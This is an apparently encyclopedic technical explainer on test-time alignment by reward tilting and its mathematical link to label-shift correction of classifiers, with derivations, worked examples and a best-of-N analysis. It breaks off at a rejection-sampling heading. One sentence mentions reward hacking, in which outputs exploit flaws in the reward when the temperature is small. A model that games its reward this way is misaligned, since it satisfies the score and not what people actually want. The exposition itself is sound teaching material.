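# Test-time alignment of generative models by reweighting their samples, and its link to post-hoc correction of classifiers

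## What does it mean to align a model by reweighting its samples?

Test-time alignment, or inference-time alignment, is a family of methods for changing what a trained generative model produces without changing the model's weights. An external function, called the reward, scores each output, and the methods alter the sampling procedure so that high-scoring outputs come up more often. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by further training and so requires access to them. Outsiders don't have that access for many of the most capable language models. As Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, developers mostly offer these models through an interface that returns outputs and little else.

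Aligning a model here means only raising the reward while staying close to the original model. Whether the reward captures what people want is a separate question. Most methods aim for one target distribution, in which the original model's probability for each output is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's reward. Statisticians use the same reweighting, applied to a few classes instead of texts or images, to correct a classifier when some classes become more common than they were in the training data.

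### Generators as distributions

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), by Lai, Song and colleagues, roughly defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over complex data, such as texts or images, well enough to produce new examples that resemble the data it learned from. Running the model draws a sample x from a distribution p. If the model takes a prompt, p is the distribution of its responses to that prompt. The trained model, left unchanged, is called the base model, and p is the base distribution. For some kinds of model, we can draw samples from p but can't compute p(x) for a given x.

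The usual kind of language model, called autoregressive, writes text from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position the network takes in everything written so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one token, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Each factor sums to one over the vocabulary, so the product sums to one over all texts. A text of n tokens takes n runs of the network, one after another. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) add in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* that the sampler cannot change a token after emitting it, so an early mistake carries through the rest of the text.

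A diffusion model works on the whole output at once and starts from noise. Its training data come from a forward process, which takes a real image and mixes in Gaussian noise, step by step, until no trace of the image remains. After i steps the state is

xᵢ = aᵢ·x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ²)·ε,

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is standard Gaussian noise and aᵢ shrinks towards zero as i grows. A network receives xᵢ and learns to predict ε, which amounts to predicting the clean image, since xᵢ and either one of them fix the other. Generation runs the other way. The sampler begins with pure noise, lets the network estimate the clean image, draws a slightly less noisy state centred between the current state and that estimate, and repeats. Lai and colleagues put the number of steps at a hundred to a thousand in the basic version. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), this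 recipe underlies the state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video.

Gaussian noise makes no sense for tokens, because there is nothing halfway between two words. Masked diffusion instead replaces more and more tokens, chosen at random, with a special mask symbol, and trains a network to fill them in. Generation starts from a fully masked sequence. At each step, the network returns a distribution over tokens for every masked position, and the sampler fills some of them. Filling several at once saves time, but the draws within a step are independent and may not fit together (Kuleshov and colleagues give the example "she sell"). *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes a loss of quality to this independence, and notes that many practitioners fill only one token per step. Masked diffusion has nonetheless been scaled to 100 billion parameters in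 LLaDA, a family of open language models, and it also generates protein and DNA sequences.

### What can serve as a reward

The reward r is a function that takes a finished output and returns a number. For chat models it is often a preference model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network learns to give the preferred response the higher number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which, as Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, write it, people prefer x to x′ with probability

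exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x′))).

This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point of a preference reward is arbitrary. The tilted distribution does not depend on the zero point either.

A classifier can also provide the reward. If it gives the probability p(y | x) that output x has label y, for example that a protein sequence is an enzyme, then log p(y | x) is a natural reward. In molecular design, the reward may come from a docking simulation, a program that estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a target protein. In *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare Glide, which is accurate but computationally demanding, with AutoDock Vina, which is much faster but less accurate. Physics-based simulations of this kind usually return a value but no gradient, which would show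 how to change the molecule to improve the value. Without a gradient, some steering methods can't be used.

Finally, a program can check answers, for instance by running generated code against tests. Hwang and colleagues do something similar in their experiments, where language models act in simulated environments (an online shop, a set of science experiments, and a crafting game modelled on Minecraft) and each environment returns a reward for what the model has done.

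All of these are easiest to define for finished outputs, but a model produces many partial outputs before it finishes one. Methods that intervene during generation need something like the soft value function, which combines the rewards of all possible completions of a partial output into one number.

### The objective and its optimum

The distribution q with the highest expected reward produces the single best output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it would happen even if the reward r captured human preferences perfectly. They argue that a full distribution is useful because it also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor, though they grant that there is a case for needing only one good output in translation or summarisation.

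The remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The objective becomes

maximise over q:  E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q ‖ p),

where E_q is the average over samples from q, and β > 0, the temperature, sets the price of moving away. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₓ q(x)·log( q(x) / p(x) ),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. It measures how much more probable q makes its own samples than p does, on average and on a log scale. It is zero when q and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and the order matters here. If q gives any probability to an output that p never produces, KL(q ‖ p) is infinite, and no finite reward can pay for that. So reweighting can promote what the base model does rarely, but it cannot add what the base model never does.

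This problem has an exact solution. The following proof is the one in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, who also study a different measure of closeness that leads to a different target. Define the tilted distribution

q*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z,  with  Z = Σₓ p(x)·exp(r(x)/β),

and assume that Z, the normalising constant, is finite. Now measure the divergence of an arbitrary q from q* instead of from p. Since log q* = log p + r/β − log Z,

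KL(q ‖ q*) = KL(q ‖ p) − E_q[r]/β + log Z.

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − β·KL(q ‖ p) = β·log Z − β·KL(q ‖ q*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, β·log Z does not depend on q, and the remaining term is never positive and is zero only at q = q*. The tilted distribution q* is therefore the unique optimum, where the objective equals β·log Z. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both the numerator of q* and Z by exp(c/β). These factors cancel, so the choice of zero point for the reward does not change q*.

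The temperature β sets how far the optimum q* is from the base model p. When β is large, exp(r/β) is nearly constant and q* stays close to p, but when β is small, q* concentrates on the samples with the highest rewards. Lai and colleagues warn that a small β in training reduces diversity and encourages reward hacking, in which outputs exploit flaws in the reward.

The definition of q* does not specify how to sample from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to fine-tune chat models, optimizes the same objective by searching for weights whose output distribution is close to q*. Test-time methods leave the weights unchanged and try to sample from q* directly. Korbak and colleagues take this as a reason to separate the question of which distribution one wants from the question of how to sample from it. A system can fail because its reward defines the wrong target or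 because its algorithm approximates the right target poorly.

### Tilting as conditioning

The same formula can also be derived from Bayes' theorem. Let y be a label that an output may or may not have, and let r(x)/β be its log-probability, log p(y | x). Then p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) equals p(x)·p(y | x), which is proportional to p(x | y). The tilted distribution is therefore the distribution of the base model's outputs given that they have the label. This holds exactly when the reward is a classifier's log-probability and β = 1, and Uehara and colleagues treat conditional generation as this special case. For language models, Korbak and colleagues call the base model the prior and exp(r/β) the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts their reading and describes a strong KL penalty as a modest update.

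At other temperatures, dividing log p(y | x) by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, so β = 0.5 is equivalent to observing the label twice independently. Reweighting can also enforce a hard rule. If a chat model must never curse, we can multiply p(x) by 0 for texts that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, which leaves the relative probabilities of the permitted texts unchanged.

When the reward comes from a preference model or a docking program, the label is more of a convenience. A probability cannot exceed one, so we subtract the largest possible reward, which leaves q* unchanged, and define an output as "accepted" with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β). The algebra is valid as long as the reward has an upper limit. But this probability need not describe any real event, and the Bayesian reading is not evidence that the reward is right.

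### Three responses

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. The table gives each response's base probability, its reward, and its tilted probability at two temperatures.

| Response | Base probability p | Reward r | p·exp(r/β), β = 1 | Tilted, β = 1 | p·exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 2.22 | 0.27 |
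| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 5.46 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.15 | 1 | Z = 8.28 | 1 |

At β = 1 the most likely response is B, although C has the highest reward, because the base model produces B three times as often as C and C's higher reward does not quite make up for the difference. At β = 0.5 C becomes the most likely response. The expected reward rises from 0.5 under the base model to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence from the base model rises from zero to 0.30 at β = 1 and 1.06 at β = 0.5.

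At β = 1, the tilted distribution scores higher than both the base model and a model that always answers C. Its expected reward is 1.06 and its divergence penalty is 0.30, so its score is about 0.77 when computed from unrounded figures. This equals log Z, as the proof requires. The base model has an expected reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.5. Always answering C gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, for a score of −0.30.

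Conditioning gives the same numbers. The largest reward is 2, so at β = 1 the acceptance probabilities are exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for A, exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 for B and 1 for C. A thousand draws from the base model contain about 600 A's, 300 B's and 100 C's, of which about 81, 110 and 100 are accepted. Their shares of the accepted samples are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

### The sum nobody can compute

Z was a sum of only three terms here. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible forms, about 10⁴⁷⁰, and for images the sum becomes an integral over every possible setting of the pixels. The base language model avoids this problem because it normalises over one token at a time. That is no longer enough when the reward is for the whole text, because the right probability for the first token then depends on the rewards of everything that could follow it. Hwang and colleagues call exact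 sampling from the tilted distribution intractable even with open weights, because an agent has many possible actions at each step and many steps to take.

Comparing two given outputs does not require Z, which cancels from the ratio of their tilted probabilities. Z equals the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the base model, so we can estimate it by sampling, but the estimate can depend heavily on rare outputs. At β = 0.5, response C contributes 5.46 of the total 8.28, yet the base model produces it only once in ten draws on average. Ten draws miss it about 35% of the time, and the estimate is then near 3.1. With real texts, the outputs that make up most of Z may be far rarer than one in ten.

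## How is a classifier corrected after training, and why is this the same calculation?

A classifier takes an input x, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a probability p(y | x) for each class y on a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Each class corresponds to a whole text or image from a generator, so the normalising constant is a sum over the list, often with only two terms. Nobody can reweight exactly over all possible texts, but for a classifier the exact calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic.

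Classifiers are usually corrected after training because some classes have become more or less common. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier trained on X-rays of which 0.1% show pneumonia. In January it flags 5% of patients. Since the classifier is the same, the patients must have changed. Its predictions for ambiguous images are still biased towards the old, low rate, so the true rate is probably above 5%.

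This is called prior shift, or label shift. The class frequencies p(y) change, but each class looks the same as before, so p(x | y) stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the class causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. The alternative they discuss is covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. In that case, a classifier with the right probabilities needs no correction.

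### The correction

Let π_y be the frequency of class y in the training data and π′_y its frequency where the classifier is now in use. Bayes' rule holds in both populations:

p(y | x) = p(x | y)·π_y / p(x)  and  p′(y | x) = p(x | y)·π′_y / p′(x).

Since p(x | y) is the same in both, dividing one equation by the other removes it:

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · (π′_y / π_y) · p(x) / p′(x).

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can drop it and rescale the results to sum to one:

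p′(y | x) = p(y | x)·(π′_y / π_y) / Σₖ p(k | x)·(π′ₖ / πₖ).

The correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then renormalises. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, already called this formula well known. Their example is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so a classifier trained on the data learns a prevalence of 50%.

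Suppose a clinic uses that classifier, and 10% of its patients have the disease. The weight for "disease" is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the weight for "no disease" is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If the classifier outputs 0.80 for a patient, the weighted values are 0.80 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "disease" and 0.20 × 1.8 = 0.36 for "no disease". They sum to 0.52, so the corrected probability of disease is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31.

The correction is simpler in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of disease to the probability of no disease. Here the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.81, and they fall by the same amount, log 9 ≈ 2.20, for every patient. The corrected probability exceeds one half only when the classifier's original output exceeds 0.90. The correction fixes the probabilities and the cut-off, but it doesn't change the order of the patients from most to least likely to be sick, so it can't make the classifier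 better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

### When nobody knows the new frequencies

Sometimes the new class frequencies are available from existing records. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, describe using a classifier of disease sub-types in a new country that has statistics on past cases but no diagnostic measurements for them. When there are no such records, we have to estimate the frequencies from new unlabelled inputs.

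One method uses the classifier's known error rates. Say it flags 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate), and it flags 18% of the new patients. If π′ is the unknown prevalence, then

0.18 = 0.9·π′ + 0.1·(1 − π′),

which gives π′ = 0.10. Taking the 18% at face value would have nearly doubled the prevalence. With more classes, the error rates form a confusion matrix C, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability, in the training population, that the classifier picks class i and the truth is class j. The frequencies of the classifier's decisions on new data equal C·w, where w lists the ratios π′_y/π_y, so inverting C gives w.

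This procedure was standard when Saerens and colleagues wrote in 2002, and Lipton and colleagues trace it to epidemiology in the 1960s. Lipton and colleagues add a theory of when it works. Besides prior shift, the procedure requires that every class in the new population also occurs in the training data, and that C has an inverse, which it lacks if the classifier can't distinguish two classes. They also bound the error, which shrinks as labelled and unlabelled data accumulate and grows as C gets closer to having no inverse. In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimated prevalence by 1.25 points. With a sensitivity of 55% and a false-positive rate of 45%, it would move the estimate by 10 points.

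This method needs only the classifier's decisions, so it doesn't require accurate probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) also describes a soft version, which averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting decisions.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a different method, which estimates the class frequencies in the new data by expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with unobserved quantities. The first estimate is the class frequencies in the training data. Each step corrects every output on the new data using the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities for each class, and takes these averages as the next estimate.

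Suppose the classifier from the last example, trained at 50% prevalence, gives each flagged patient a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. If it flags 18% of patients, the average probability is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.1 ≈ 0.24. Correcting the outputs for a prevalence of 24% lowers the average to 0.16, and further rounds give 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11. The averages approach 0.10, the same answer as before. Corrected for that prevalence, a flagged patient's probability is 0.50.

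To compare the two methods, Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes. They applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases in which they varied the frequency of one class. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| True frequency | EM estimate | Matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
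| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

When the prevalence is not 50%, both methods underestimate the shift, and the matrix method underestimates it more. Part of its error may arise because Saerens and colleagues estimated the matrix from the training set, where a classifier usually makes fewer mistakes than on new data. The accuracy columns understate the errors in both methods' estimates, because accuracy depends only on which class gets the higher probability. Using an estimated prevalence of 14.7% instead of the true 10% changes an output of 0.80 to 0.41 instead of 0.31, but lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points.

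### Rare classes and uncertain frequencies

Many image datasets have a few common classes and a long tail of rare ones. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) uses a dataset with 6,472 images of its most common species and 5 of its rarest. A classifier can do well on such data while hardly ever predicting a rare species. Researchers therefore often measure balanced error, the average of the error rates within each class. This is the error rate the classifier would have if all K classes were equally common, so researchers set the new class frequencies to 1/K and don't have to estimate them.

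For this case Menon and colleagues introduced logit adjustment in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2021). A logit f_y is the number a network computes for class y before it turns its outputs into probabilities, which are proportional to exp(f_y). Multiplying a probability by a weight is therefore the same as adding the weight's logarithm to the logit. The rule is to pick the class with the largest value of

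f_y − τ·log π_y.

At τ = 1 this is the prior-shift correction with equal new class frequencies, which *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives from Bayes' rule. The term log(1/K) drops out because it is the same for every class. For the snakes, the rule raises the rarest species' score by log(6472/5) ≈ 7.2 relative to the most common one's. A larger τ favours rare classes more strongly, and in practice people tune τ on held-out data.

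Equal class frequencies are a convention, though, and the real ones may be quite different. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts* (Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) introduces DROPS, a method that seeks the classifier with the highest worst-case accuracy over all class frequencies g within a distance δ of a target. At δ = 0, this is the accuracy at the target frequencies, and when δ is very large, it is the accuracy on the worst class. The best classifier still multiplies p(y | x) by g_y/π_y, but g is now the least favourable set of frequencies within the allowed distance.

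To find g, the algorithm corrects the classifier for the current g, measures the loss ℓ_y on each class with held-out data, and sets the new g_y proportional to u_y·exp(ℓ_y/λ), where u is the target. It adjusts λ to stay within the limit δ. If two equally common classes have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and λ is 0.5, their frequencies become 0.31 and 0.69. This update is also a tilt of the target frequencies, with the loss as reward and λ as temperature.

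### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The derivation from Bayes' rule used the true p(y | x), but a network's output is only an estimate of it. The formula works if the outputs are calibrated, which means that among all cases with an output of 0.80, about 80% belong to the class. Suppose that only 70% of them do in the population with 50% prevalence. The correct probability at 10% prevalence is then 0.21, but the formula returns 0.31. The error in log-odds is 0.54 too high both before and after the correction.

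The EM method also uses these probabilities to estimate the new frequencies, so miscalibration can distort both the estimated frequencies and the corrected outputs. Estimating the frequencies from the confusion matrix avoids the first problem but not the second, because even correct frequencies can't repair an individual output that was already wrong. Lipton and colleagues instead use their estimated ratios to retrain the classifier, weighting each training example by the ratio for its class.

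In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) found it important to calibrate before adapting. They divide all logits by a number T, add a constant b_y for each class, and fit T and the constants on labelled data from the training population. For DROPS, Wei and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the resulting classifier can be than the best possible one. More validation data shrinks one term of the bound but not the other, which is the average gap between the network's probabilities and the true ones.

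A network can also learn class frequencies that differ from those in its training data. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, averaged a network's predictions over its training set and found that it favoured the common classes even more than their counts implied. They therefore replaced π_y with this average. They tested the change on a version of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the images distributed very unevenly among the classes (an imbalance factor of 200). The uncorrected network reached 43.4% accuracy on balanced test data. Correcting by class counts gave most of the gain, raising accuracy to 48.7%, and correcting by the network's own average raised it to 49.6%.

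To calibrate a classifier, Heiser and colleagues choose one multiplier per class so that the average prediction on the new data matches the known class frequencies, whatever kind of shift has occurred. If the frequencies are exact, this adjustment is guaranteed not to increase log-loss, the average of −log of the probability given to the true class. It can still increase the Brier score, which measures squared error. In their experiments, the adjustment usually reduced the loss even when they knew the frequencies only approximately.

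Correcting each class by a constant cannot help if the classes look different in use than they did in training. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that a handful of training images may represent a rare class poorly, so that p(x | y) in effect differs between training and use. Sun and colleagues handle one version of this problem by using finer classes. If a disease looks different in two groups of patients and the mix of groups changes, then p(x | disease) changes too, but p(x | disease, group) may not. They train the classifier to predict disease and group together, correct for the new frequencies of these pairs, and sum the probabilities over groups.

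### Detectors, CLIP and a sequential test

Three papers from 2026 apply such corrections, two of them in cases that do not fully meet the assumptions. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, add a single constant to the log-odds of nine existing detectors of AI-generated images. The detectors had been trained on fakes from one generator and tended to classify fakes from other generators as real. Yang and colleagues chose the constant using 100 images from the test data. They minimised the estimated error if the images were labelled, and otherwise looked for a balance point in the distribution of the log-odds, which should have one peak for real images and one for fakes.

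Averaged over ten runs and 16 generators, the labelled version raised accuracy by 1.6 to 10.1 percentage points, depending on the detector, and the unlabelled version by 0.9 to 7.8. On a second benchmark with eight generators, the gains were 4.9 to 16.2 points with labels and 1.5 to 15.8 without. The detector RINE went from 81.8% to 97.9% there, so it had already been separating real from fake quite well, but with the cut-off in the wrong place. Where a detector could not separate them, the constant did not help or even lowered accuracy. CNNSpot, an older detector, had an accuracy of 50.0% on images from the generator BigGAN, which is chance level. Its accuracy was 49.1% with the labelled constant and 38.1% with the unlabelled one.

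The constant makes up for a change in what fakes look like. Prior-shift correction uses the same arithmetic but assumes that only the frequency of fakes changes. Here that correction would be log 1 = 0, because real and fake images were equally common in training and in the tests. To justify the constant, Yang and colleagues assume that the density of the new fakes is roughly a constant multiple of the density of the old ones, wherever new fakes occur. Taken literally, this could hold only if the new fakes were a subset of the old ones in unchanged proportions, because both densities must integrate to one. It is safer to read the method as tuning the cut-off, which works when a new generator shifts the log-odds of most fakes by a similar amount. On a website where 1% of images are fake, rather than half as in the tests, the log-odds would need a further correction of log(1/99) ≈ −4.6.

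In *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026) correct a classifier while it runs. CLIP classifies images by matching them to written class names. On damaged images it predicts some classes too often, and adapting it to be more confident can make this worse. On one test with ten classes, for example, about a quarter of predictions fell on a single class. Kim and colleagues keep a running average of the predicted class frequencies and subtract its logarithm from the logits.

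They tested this on three image sets with 15 kinds of damage at the highest severity. When added to a method that already had two other components, the correction raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, for example from 36.3% to 36.9% on the largest set, ImageNet-C. With only one of the other components, it added 1.0 to 1.4 points. With neither, it added 5.2 points to the basic adapted CLIP on ImageNet-C, so its value depends on how much skew the other components have left.

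The method assumes that the true classes are about equally common. EM also begins by averaging the predictions on new data, but it treats an excess of one class as a sign that the class has become more common, and raises that class's probability. Kim and colleagues treat the same excess as a bias and lower the probability. The average alone can't show which interpretation is right. If a quarter of the images actually showed one class, Kim and colleagues' correction would push the predictions away from the truth.

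Labelled outcomes can help to settle such questions. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) starts with a correction proposed in advance from outside knowledge. Labelled cases then arrive one at a time. For each case, we divide the probability that the corrected model gave to the true outcome by the probability that the original model gave it, and we keep a running product of these ratios.

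For the patient with an output of 0.80, the ratio is 0.31/0.80 ≈ 0.38 if the patient turns out to be sick and 0.69/0.20 ≈ 3.46 if healthy. If the original model is right, these outcomes have probabilities 0.80 and 0.20, so the average ratio is exactly 1. In that case, by a standard inequality, the running product of the ratios has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. We can therefore check the product after every case and stop as soon as it exceeds 20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

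Choi tried the test on simulated data in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. False alarms occurred in 3.25% of 2,000 runs. When the proposed shift was real, the test detected it within 50 cases 96.3% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a test with the number of cases fixed beforehand. But when the true variance was twice the variance the model predicted, false alarms rose to 36.45%, so the test depends on calibration as well. Passing the test means the correction predicts better than no correction, but a shift of a somewhat different size might also have passed.

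### The correction as a tilt

To see that the correction is a tilt, take p(y | x) as the base distribution, over the classes for a given input, and set

r(y)/β = log(π′_y / π_y).

Then exp(r(y)/β) is the ratio of new to old frequency, and the tilted distribution

p(y | x)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x),  with  Z(x) = Σₖ p(k | x)·exp(r(k)/β),

is the corrected classifier, term by term. At β = 1, the clinic's rewards are log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for "disease" and log 1.8 ≈ 0.59 for "no disease", and their difference is the 2.20 by which the log-odds fell. The optimality proof for the tilted distribution therefore covers the corrected classifier as well.

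Logit adjustment fits the same form with r(y) = −log π_y and β = 1/τ. Rarer classes get a higher reward, and a larger τ corresponds to a lower temperature. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, writes label shift as exponential tilting for numerical outcomes. If the reward is the outcome y itself and the prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the corrected prediction is also normal, with mean μ + σ²/β and the same variance. So the tilt can be exact even when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as long as the normalising constant can be calculated.

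In a classifier, the constant Z(x) equals p′(x)/p(x), as derived above, so it measures how many times as common the input is in the new population as in the old one. For the patient with an output of 0.80 it was 0.52, so X-rays like this one are about half as common in the clinic as in the study. The EM method is a search for the new frequencies that maximize the product of Z(x) over all new inputs. This is feasible only because each Z(x) is a short sum.

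We can also get the correction by discarding cases, as with the three responses. Of 1,000 people in the study with an output of 0.80, 800 are sick and 200 are healthy. If we keep every healthy person in the study and one in nine of the sick, the ratio of sick to healthy changes from the study's one to one to the clinic's one to nine. About 89 of the 289 people left with that output are sick, or 31%.

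The formula is the same for a generator, but the weights mean something different. A classifier's weights describe a population, so data can show that they are wrong. A reward for chat answers usually expresses a preference, and β is a choice about how far to follow it, so there is often no population whose answers the tilted distribution should match. Calibration therefore plays a different role too. A classifier's p must match real frequencies, but a generator's target is defined from the model's own p, so tilting a badly calibrated generator can still give exactly the intended distribution.

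The results are also used differently. A classifier commonly reports only its top class, which is why Saerens and colleagues lost so little accuracy when they estimated 14.7% instead of 10%. A generator draws from the whole distribution, so an error in the weights changes how often every output appears, including those that would never be the most probable.

The main difference is the number of possible outputs. With two classes, or even a thousand, a program can multiply every probability by its weight and add up the results. A generator can produce too many texts or images for that, so the program can apply weights only to the ones it has drawn.

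## What can be done by scoring finished samples?

Best-of-N, rejection sampling, importance resampling and Markov chain Monte Carlo can all be run using only complete outputs from a generator and their rewards. They don't need the model's weights, the probabilities of its outputs or a gradient of the reward. All but best-of-N are designed to sample from the tilted distribution, and all four work poorly when the outputs we want are rare.

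### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N independent outputs, computes their rewards and returns the one with the highest. The draws can run in parallel. When no two outputs have the same reward, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, the method returns output x with probability

F(x)ᴺ − F⁻(x)ᴺ,

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw has a reward of at most r(x), and F⁻(x) the probability that its reward is lower than r(x). Take the earlier example of three responses A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-3 returns A only if all three draws are A, which has probability 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. It returns C unless all three draws miss it, so with probability 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, and B in the remaining 51% of cases.

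Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model as log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. To derive it, let u be the share of the base model's outputs that have a lower reward than a given output. If no single output has a noticeable probability and there are no ties, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a base sample, and the highest of N such values has density N·uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(N·uᴺ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. E[log u] is −1/N, which gives the formula.

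Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If no output has a probability above δ, the true divergence is at most 2N(N−1)δ lower than the formula's value. This gap is negligible for long texts. With δ at one in a million and N = 16, for example, it is below 0.0005. The gap can be large for short answers. For prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where a few answers have most of the probability, Beirami and colleagues found the formula well above the true divergence at N of about 20. In the three-response example, best-of-64 nearly always returns C, and its divergence is 2.29, while the formula gives 3.17. The true divergence in this example cannot exceed log 10 ≈ 2.30 for any N.

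A similar argument limits the win rate, which is how often best-of-N beats a single base sample. If best-of-N draws N independent samples and the base model draws one more, that extra sample is as likely as any other to be the best, so the win rate is at most N/(N+1), or 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate, provided the learned reward mostly agrees with the true one about which of two typical responses is better. If N is too large, errors in the learned reward can still determine which sample is chosen.

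### Why best-of-N is close to the tilted distribution but not equal to it

Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards. It multiplies an output's base probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹, while tilting multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. The two factors agree only if log u rises linearly with r. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that this happens for only one family of reward distributions, in which rewards have an upper limit and their distance below it follows an exponential distribution. If the mean distance is s, best-of-N is exactly the tilted distribution at β = s/(N−1). The rewards must also be continuous, so the match is at best approximate for a real language model, which has a finite set of texts.

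In practice the two are often close anyway. In the three-response example, best-of-3 compares with the tilted distribution at β = 1 as follows.

| | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 1.055 | 0.325 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.064 | 0.297 |

Best-of-3 gets slightly less reward and moves slightly further from the base model. Its divergence from the tilted distribution is only 0.037. This number is small because, by the optimality proof for the tilted distribution, a method whose objective falls short of the optimum by ε has a divergence of exactly ε/β from that distribution. So any method that balances reward and divergence from the base model nearly optimally must produce nearly the tilted distribution, and experiments have repeatedly found that best-of-N balances the two well.

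Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use a version of this argument to prove that the two methods become equivalent for long outputs. They assume that tokens are independent and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to tokens that depend on earlier ones. Their guarantee is for the divergence divided by the length, so the total divergence may still grow. N also has to increase exponentially with length.

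Drawing more candidates also moves best-of-N to a more extreme target, whereas the other methods use additional samples to get closer to a fixed target set by β. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) gives a formula for the β that matches a given N when rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation σ. N = 64 corresponds to β ≈ 0.45σ, and N = 1,024 to β ≈ 0.32σ. The formula matches only the most likely reward. As N grows, the rewards of best-of-N outputs bunch together, while those of the tilted distribution keep the spread σ.

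### Rejection sampling

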